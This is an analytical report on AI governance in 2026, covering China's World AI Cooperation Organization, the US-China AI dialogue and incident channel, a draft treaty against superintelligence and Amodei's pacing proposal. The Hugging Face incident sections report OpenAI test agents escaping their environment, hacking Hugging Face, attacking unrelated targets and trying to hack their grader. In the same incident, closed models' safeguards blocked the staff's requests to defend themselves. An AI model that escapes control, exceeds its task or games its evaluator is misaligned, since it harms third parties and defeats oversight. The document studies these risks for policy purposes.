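According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony, nearly a year after Li's proposal. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries, including Ethiopia, and twelve Asian countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

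More countries signed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November China counted 38 founding members. It evidently let countries that joined later count as founders, which is an easy and sensible way to reward those that hesitated.

The signatories extend beyond China's allies. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela have their own quarrels with Washington, but Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have long tried to deal with both China and the United States, and the promise that membership would not limit their other partnerships suits them well. Membership is not yet global. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026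 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but only 29 countries signed the agreement. Many governments were evidently willing to send someone to Shanghai but not to join, or at least not straight away.

The 29 did not include the United States, Canada or any member of the European Union. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. An administration that objects to the UN in this role is unlikely to accept an organization in Shanghai, particularly one whose founding ideas include an open complaint against American export controls.

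The Europeans' reasons are less clear, and they did not necessarily just follow Washington. When China set up the infrastructure bank, Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined despite American objections, partly because they expected contracts and influence over the bank's lending. WAICO offers them less, since they already have several other forums and the EU's AI Act, and they do not need training from China. Most of them also now regard Chinese technology as a security problem. European governments want any AI agreement to protect individual rights, while China puts more emphasis on each state's right to govern AI in its own way.

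### A seat at whose table?

The best argument for WAICO is that companies in two countries train nearly all frontier models, so the other 190 or so countries will live with decisions they had no part in. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made this case at the conference. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in remarks that Xinhua reported, adding that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

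Guterres's presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but his principle that a handful of countries should not govern AI also means that China should not govern it through an organization it hosts. Whether WAICO gives Togo a real say depends on the voting rules and on whether frontier developers pay attention to the members' decisions.

Many members may care more about getting AI than about governing it. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's ministry of innovation attributed the decision to join to the country's growing commitment to AI and its wish for stronger partnerships in the digital sector. Such a country would benefit from trained engineers and a working model in a local language even if the organization never restrained anyone. About a month before the signing, the US government made China's offer more attractive by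 cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and no one can cut off a government's access to one it has already downloaded.

Critics look at the same facts and see a state-backed sales network. WAICO's three technical functions all suit Chinese companies. Common standards help whichever firms already build to them. Matching supply with demand will often mean matching Chinese suppliers with foreign customers, since China is the only member with leading AI companies. Support for open-source AI favors the country that gives away the strongest models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Zhang quotes approvingly, said in 2025 that Beijing had a clear mandate to spread AI through society, while the United States had concentrated on building the most advanced models. If he is right, China has good reason to want adoption to matter more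 than having the most advanced models.

This criticism is mostly correct, but it matters less than critics suppose. American companies also benefit when other countries adopt American standards, and the Trump administration openly promotes AI exports. A sale can benefit the buyer as well as the seller. The danger is dependence. If a government runs its hospitals and tax offices on Chinese cloud services, Beijing will be able to pressure it, just as Washington can pressure users of American services. The risk is much smaller if the government runs open-weight models on its own computers, although it would still rely on China for new versions. A member could therefore judge WAICO by whether it spreads open-weight models or cloud services.

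A second suspicion is that China wants to use the organization to loosen American export controls. China clearly wants them gone and has objected to them, directly or by implication, at every stage since 2023. But WAICO has no authority over American trade law. It could pass resolutions calling the controls unfair, which Washington would ignore, or it could make other countries less willing to copy or enforce them. That reluctance would matter because chips reach China through third countries and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. How far members would go is uncertain. A government that helped China get around the controls could lose its own access to American chips, and China has no replacement to offer until Huawei can make many more.

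WAICO may also divide the world in the way China says it wants to avoid. In an article that Zhang quotes, the political scientist Zeng Jinghan argued that America's pursuit of supremacy risks splitting international standards. But WAICO, which has 38 member countries and no Western ones, could also split them by writing standards in Shanghai. So could the American-led coalition that AI executives proposed to the G7 in June 2026. If both succeed, most countries will have to choose between two rulebooks, and neither will apply to all the companies that build frontier AI.

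### Does the principle bind China?

In 2017, a State Council plan publicly set the goal of making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The state has since invested in chips, models and consumer products, Hürriyet Daily News notes. According to official figures, China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. Inventors in China published over 43,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, more than in the entire previous decade.

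China could become the leading AI power without breaking the principle, because a country can want to be first without wanting to dominate. But Chinese officials have not said where leadership ends and dominance begins. When they complain of dominance, they usually mean that a country is controlling who gets chips or forming an exclusive group. By that standard, a state that shares its technology generously is not dominating, however far ahead it gets. Someone worried about a decisive military advantage would want a limit on the lead itself, because a state with such an advantage can stop sharing at any time.

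The principle also constrains China very little at the moment, because the United States is ahead and a rule against dominance would restrain it first. Rare earths, where China controls most of the world's processing, give some idea of how it behaves when it is the stronger party. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China restricted exports and left foreign manufacturers short of supplies. This was retaliation, and other powers would probably have done the same, but it shows that Beijing is willing to use its control of a vital supply as leverage.

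Military AI is the harder test of China's proposal. In its 2019 defense white paper, China described warfare as moving towards an "intelligent" form, and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for the responsible use of military AI. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China does not reject every restraint on military AI.

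China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that no human has any control over it during its mission and that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the definition could exclude most of what the Chinese and American armed forces are likely to build. It could also exclude a drone swarm that chose its own targets but had an off switch. WAICO's three priorities do not include military use.

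So nothing in China's position yet binds it in a way that would reassure a suspicious rival. The position may still be sincere. A country that is behind has good reason to fear domination by the leader, and Xi can mean what he said in Shanghai while still hoping that China ends up in the lead. But such a country's preferences may change when it catches up.

This is an argument for taking China up on the offer soon. A state is most willing to accept a binding rule against dominance while it thinks it would otherwise be dominated. Washington could ask Beijing to back the principle with a real concession, such as letting outsiders test Chinese frontier models before release, on the same terms as American ones, or accepting an equal limit on the largest training runs. If China refused, the United States would have learned something about China's commitment to the principle while giving up little.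 Dodge and Hochberg's objection that China would sign and then cheat would still apply, and only inspections could answer it. American officials also have reason to hesitate because China could ask them to accept the same rule, and Trump has said he intends to win.

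## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had put very little about AI in writing. A sentence from 2024 covers nuclear weapons, and a short passage from September 2026 covers a dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The two countries are far from agreeing to an equal limit on training runs. American officials have described further understandings in speeches and interviews, but these accounts are weaker evidence than a text because Chinese officials have not approved the wording and may remember the conversations differently.

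### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, as Kissinger and Allison had urged. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Sullivan writes that this meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two sides held no second session before Biden left office.

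At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. China's consent meant more than the modest wording suggests because, according to Sullivan, Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly with its partner to accept it.

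The commitment is narrow and leaves both armed forces free to use AI to detect an attack, recommend targets and transmit orders. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would still formally control the decision. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance, but neither has much reason to cheat, since a machine that could launch missiles by itself would endanger its owner too. A government would have more reason if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it developed its "dead hand" launch system.

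### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first summit, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The Washington Examiner noted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) that these would be the first such talks under Trump.

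On September 20, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed what SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) calls a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

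According to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Some Western coverage called it simply the first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva. The two governments had sent an awkward mixture of technical experts and diplomats to Geneva. Bessent and He, by contrast, are senior enough to make a deal and are used to bargaining with each other. But they usually negotiate over tariffs, and a trade dispute could now interrupt the talks on safety.

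In public, the two presidents sounded further apart than their negotiators did. On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), who reports both remarks in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thinks the administration's public posture did not match its private diplomacy.

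### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its account of the state visit's results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on September 25. China published eight points the next day. Nobody seems to have released a text that both governments signed, so the best evidence of what they agreed is the overlap between these two accounts.

The overlap is substantial. The American passage on AI, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announces a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The seventh point in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same two elements in nearly the same words. The differences are these:

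- **The name.** The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reports that both leaders agreed to use that term for AI. China's list includes no such agreement and calls the forum the AI Dialogue. China National Radio's Chinese version likewise uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout. Trump's own account, in *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), was only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.
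- **The date.** The American text promised the next exchange by November 2026, and the Chinese text promised it in November.
- **The armed forces.** Directly after its eight points, China added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the plan to speed up this work to both governments.

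The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble if an American official had to decide whether an accident with a fairly ordinary model was an "SI incident".

The governments also differ about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Two days later a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing was changing its position, since the new mechanism looked more like the limited American approach than China's broader one. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China would stay in touch with the United States through the dialogue but that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik. Washington therefore accepts the dialogue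 only if it stays limited, and Beijing treats it as a supplement to broader governance through the UN. They can work together on that basis as long as neither tries to widen the agenda.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the third summit in a speech in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and set up the alert channel while continuing to compete. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

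Three claims about AI came out of the meeting, and they differ in authority. According to China's official account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control, as Xi had said in September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

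Neither government has included the guardrails or the military understanding in a written statement. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

If Bessent's words are taken literally, the understanding would go much further than the Lima sentence. Both navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule that a human must take part in every military decision involving AI would seem to forbid automatic fire, unless switching the gun on beforehand counts as taking part. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is so narrow that few real weapons would meet it. Perhaps the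 leaders agreed on a general sentiment and Bessent stated it more firmly on television. Until somebody writes the understanding down, neither government can fairly accuse the other of breaking it.

It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on November 17. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session with a date and a list of participants. They may count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, or their officials may have met quietly. If they missed the date, that would be a poor start, since the dialogue has so far produced mainly a timetable.

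### How an incident channel works

Any such channel requires agreement on what triggers a message, who sends it, what it contains, and what the receiver does next. For the AI channel, almost nothing on these points is public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that the governments have not said who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

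Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teletype link. Washington and Moscow set up this direct link in 1963 because, during the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Each government would write in its own language. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate and had no other purpose. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have taken the planes for an American intervention.

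The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is in some ways a closer model. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. Without giving up any ships, the two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop aiming their guns and missiles in mock attacks, and to warn of dangerous exercises several days ahead. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints.

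| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A leader's judgment that there is an emergency | A dangerous maneuver, a collision or a planned exercise | "Incidents", which neither text defines |
| Who sends it | Heads of government, through trained operators | Ships' captains by signal, then naval attachés | Unannounced |
| What it contains | Free text | Agreed signals and the facts of the case | Unannounced |
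| What happens next | The other leader replies | The navies review the incident every year | Unannounced |

The hotline needed no rule for when to use it because a president can recognize a nuclear crisis. But a dangerous AI event may look trivial at first, and the people who notice it work for a company. A 1971 agreement is a better precedent for deciding when to send a message. In it, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An AI version could name a few events that always require a message, such as an AI agent operating on foreign computers outside its developer's control. Officials will stop reading the alerts if the list is too long, but if the threshold is too high, the line will go unused for years and nobody will know how to use it when it matters.

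The sender has to be a government office that can reach both the company and the leadership at any hour. It also has to learn of incidents quickly. California's AI safety law of 2025 gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. Each country therefore needs a faster domestic reporting rule before its half of the channel can be very useful.

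What a message should contain depends on what the receiver could do with it:

- If an AI agent is loose on the internet, the receiver needs the addresses it is working from and signs by which to recognize it, so that network operators can block it and search for copies.
- If a model has helped someone work on a dangerous pathogen, the receiver needs the type of pathogen and anything known about the person, so that laboratories and border officials can watch for both.
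- If a military system has malfunctioned, the receiver mainly needs to hear quickly that nobody ordered what it did, so that its own forces hold their fire.

A first message could go out within an hour or two and cover what happened, whether it is still happening, whether anyone intended it, and whom to call. Technical details could follow.

The receiver also has to decide whether to believe the message, since a government whose hackers had been caught would claim it was an accident. An admission is most convincing when it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a government that had ordered the attack would have no reason to reveal it. A sender that waits until the incident is in the news loses most of that credibility.

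Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis arrives. The history of earlier channels between the two countries supports their argument. In August 2022, China broke off several military and civilian dialogues to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Chinese leaders have tended to treat communication as a favor they can withdraw, whereas Soviet leaders treated the hotline as a safety device that both sides needed most when relations were worst. If Beijing shut down an AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan, the two countries would lose it just when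 a stray AI agent was most likely to look like an attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend themselves, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Roytburg, so the staff fought off the attack with an open-source model from China. The company's head, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council about the incident in September.

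Washington would have needed the most information, and would have needed it from the two companies. OpenAI could have told it whether the agents were still running, what they had been trying to do, and whether copies existed elsewhere. Hugging Face could have told it what the agents had reached and whether they had altered any of the models that others download. A line to Beijing would not have provided this information, and without the companies' answers Washington would have had nothing reliable to pass on.

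Beijing would have needed much less. Chinese companies publish many of their models through Hugging Face, so they had an interest in knowing whether anyone had tampered with the files. China's government would have wanted to know that this was a company's accident, not an American cyber operation, and whether the agents might turn up on Chinese networks. Five or six sentences would have been enough. Beijing would not have needed to know how the agents escaped, which OpenAI would have had good reason to keep quiet until it had fixed the weakness.

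Under Bessent's original proposal, the channel probably would not have required even those few sentences, since a break-in at one private company may not count as a threat to national security. That would have been a missed opportunity, because an incident that embarrasses a company without alarming anyone is a good occasion for the two governments to practice reporting. The first to report one could fairly ask the other to do the same later.

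The reverse case, in which a Chinese company's agents break into an American hospital network during a test, is harder. Because a Chinese state-sponsored group has already used AI agents for spying, American officials would be inclined to read a message about an accident as a cover story. They would want evidence, such as the company's logs, but Beijing would hesitate to hand over anything that showed how a leading Chinese laboratory works. If the agents run on an open-weight model that a stranger has downloaded, no developer is watching them, so there may be nobody who can send a message. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap in the channel could become large.

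### Talks that limit nobody

The steps so far reduce one danger, that of a government mistaking an accident for an attack or a rival's silence for a plot. This is worth having, and neither side has to trust the other very far or give up any part of its position in the race, so most of the usual objections to a treaty with China do not apply. Former American officials whom Chow interviewed also expect that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, and may say less in the talks as a result.

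Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue for such talks in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, saying that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. The evidence supports their view that neither country is ready to slow down. Bessent's plans for the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither September text requires a company to delay a release, shrink a training run or let in an inspector.

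The channel is therefore a real gain for people who mainly fear a war that nobody wanted, but it changes very little for those who mainly fear loss of control in a race. A message that an AI system has escaped is useful only if somebody can still stop the system. The channel also would not tell either government whether its rival was secretly racing, which is what each most needs to know before it holds back. Leaders might point to the dialogue as proof that they have dealt with the problem, but neither government was about to accept limits on its own AI before the dialogue existed.

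The two governments have carefully kept AI safety separate from competition, as their dispute over chips shows. Looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in September, Roytburg reports, but the AI talks did not cover them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the Board of Trade that the leaders set up after their May summit also seems to exclude export controls. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Shenzhen.

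China could have answered by canceling the AI talks, as it canceled others in 2022. Instead Xi met Trump as planned, and they agreed to extend their trade truce. That is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that safety talks can survive a dispute over hardware. But they may survive only because they require so little of either side. Talks about limiting AI itself would have to cover chips, because the number of chips each side owns is one of the first things the two governments would have to count.

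## Agreements that would limit or slow AI development

Neither government has offered to limit its own AI, but people outside government have worked out how such a limit could work. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The best-known alternative is pacing, which Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026. It would slow progress without stopping it.

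### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. The institute, an American organization, has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, since governments guard against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They accept that no government is ready to sign the treaty.

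The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce such a system, so Scher and colleagues would limit things governments can count. Any unauthorized run above the limits would break the treaty, whatever the developer meant to build.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would write the detailed rules, review training runs and coordinate inspections, and either power could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

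The limits on training use floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

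These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the maximum, and GPT-4, from 2023, probably used about twenty times as much. Scher and colleagues chose them because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms will make training runs of the same size produce more capable models. The technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

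The treaty would also require every government, within 120 days, to register all chip clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into facilities that inspectors can visit. Private owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use for a banned run. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the council could cap how many are made worldwide each year.

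Limits on computing would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match today's 10²⁴-operation runs in a little over four years, and an ordinary home computer might eventually be dangerous. They would therefore restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

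### What a laboratory could still do

Under the treaty, a company like OpenAI or Moonshot could keep selling its existing models, provided they ran on monitored chips. It could probably keep looking for better ways to prompt them, because the treaty does not count prompting among the methods used to create frontier models. It could also make small adjustments to them through further training, or build a specialized model for drug discovery.

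The company would need permission to train a successor to its flagship model, publish a more efficient training method, or move a cluster to a new data center. American and Chinese officials could interview its researchers, and both governments might station auditors in its offices.

A treaty that lets people keep running existing models assumes that those models cannot do much toward creating superintelligence, which may no longer be true. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do so, but warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need to restrict some uses of existing models, and inspectors would find those restrictions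 harder to check than limits on training.

### Outsiders, breaches and exit

States that did not join the agreement could not expect to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although members could end that access too. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

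A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then impose more monitoring, make the government give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions" against any state that appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, could not annex territory, and would have to end the operation once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), except that a treaty would define when sabotage is legitimate.

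The procedure is weakest in disputes between China and the United States, where it matters most. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Their draft does let any member with credible evidence take protective action alone, subject to later review by the council. In a serious dispute with the other power, a government that could not get an inspection might therefore have to choose between doing nothing and using force. The drafters could easily fix this by denying the suspected state a vote.

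A member could leave after giving a year's notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be the target of protective action. This might deter a small country, although North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The United States or China would be unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each power could permanently switch off the other's clusters.

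The treaty has no end date, but the two powers might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. Because no government would accept all this at once, Scher and colleagues suggest a gradual start. The first step could be a joint declaration by the United States and China that neither will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems.

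### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. A few days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

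In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models are an excellent subject for study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well. Companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

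His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check how the company trains its models, not only the finished products, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
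3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the evaluators had started work and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace development and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

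Other companies' first responses were supportive but not specific. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, but delaying one product does not limit how fast a company develops the next. Neither response matched Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in.

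### Asking for help while holding China back

Amodei's essay also urged the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chip-making machines out of China, act against smugglers, and limit Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing AI development while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

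Amodei is open about this combination. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), and in November he again called for safety talks together with firm export controls. He rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, he tells people who fear that a slowdown would help China that America has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei supports three bills in Congress, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

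The combination makes sense because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the measured American lead is only three to eight months. If America took a year longer to reach a dangerous level of capability and China kept to its present speed, China would get there four to nine months before America. The lead is too short to absorb the slowdown, so China has to slow down too. Export controls might slow China without its consent, and slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Anthropic can therefore start pacing, and other American companies can follow, before China agrees to do the same.

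The drawback is in the third step, where China would agree to slow down while the United States kept trying to slow it further. In the two-state example, a state that expects to suffer more from being behind needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back, and a tighter embargo gives China reason to expect to suffer more. China too would be safer if American laboratories were more careful, but it would probably stay in second place.

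*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it second permanently. It recommends that Washington use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal. This could work only if Beijing believes that signing would end the pressure. Amodei wants to keep the controls during the talks, but Washington cannot win a concession with a restriction it refuses to trade away. A Council on Foreign Relations article from before the May summit also recommends combining dialogue with pressure, but on the more pessimistic grounds that Beijing is not very willing to make or keep firm safety commitments.

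Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so joining would end most of the American chip embargo on China, although sales of chip-making machines would still need both powers' approval. The treaty is stricter than pacing, but it can be more generous to China on chips because inspectors would make sure that nobody used them to train a more powerful AI. Under pacing, development continues, so each chip sold to China could still help it catch up.

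Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In Bauschard's view, Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination, or why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. This criticism is fair for a lead of a few months at today's pace of development, but weaker if AI is accelerating its own development, which is Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

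Despite the ministry's anger, Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue within two weeks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss pacing AI development.

### A halt or a slower pace

| | Draft treaty | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, chip clusters and some research | The speed at which companies make models more capable |
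| For how long | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Long enough to gain perhaps a year or two |
| Who has to start | The United States and China together | One company, with China joining last |
| Chips for China | Allowed under monitoring | Denied |
| Who bears most of the cost | AI developers, chip designers, investors, and people who would benefit from better AI | Frontier companies, and China through export controls |

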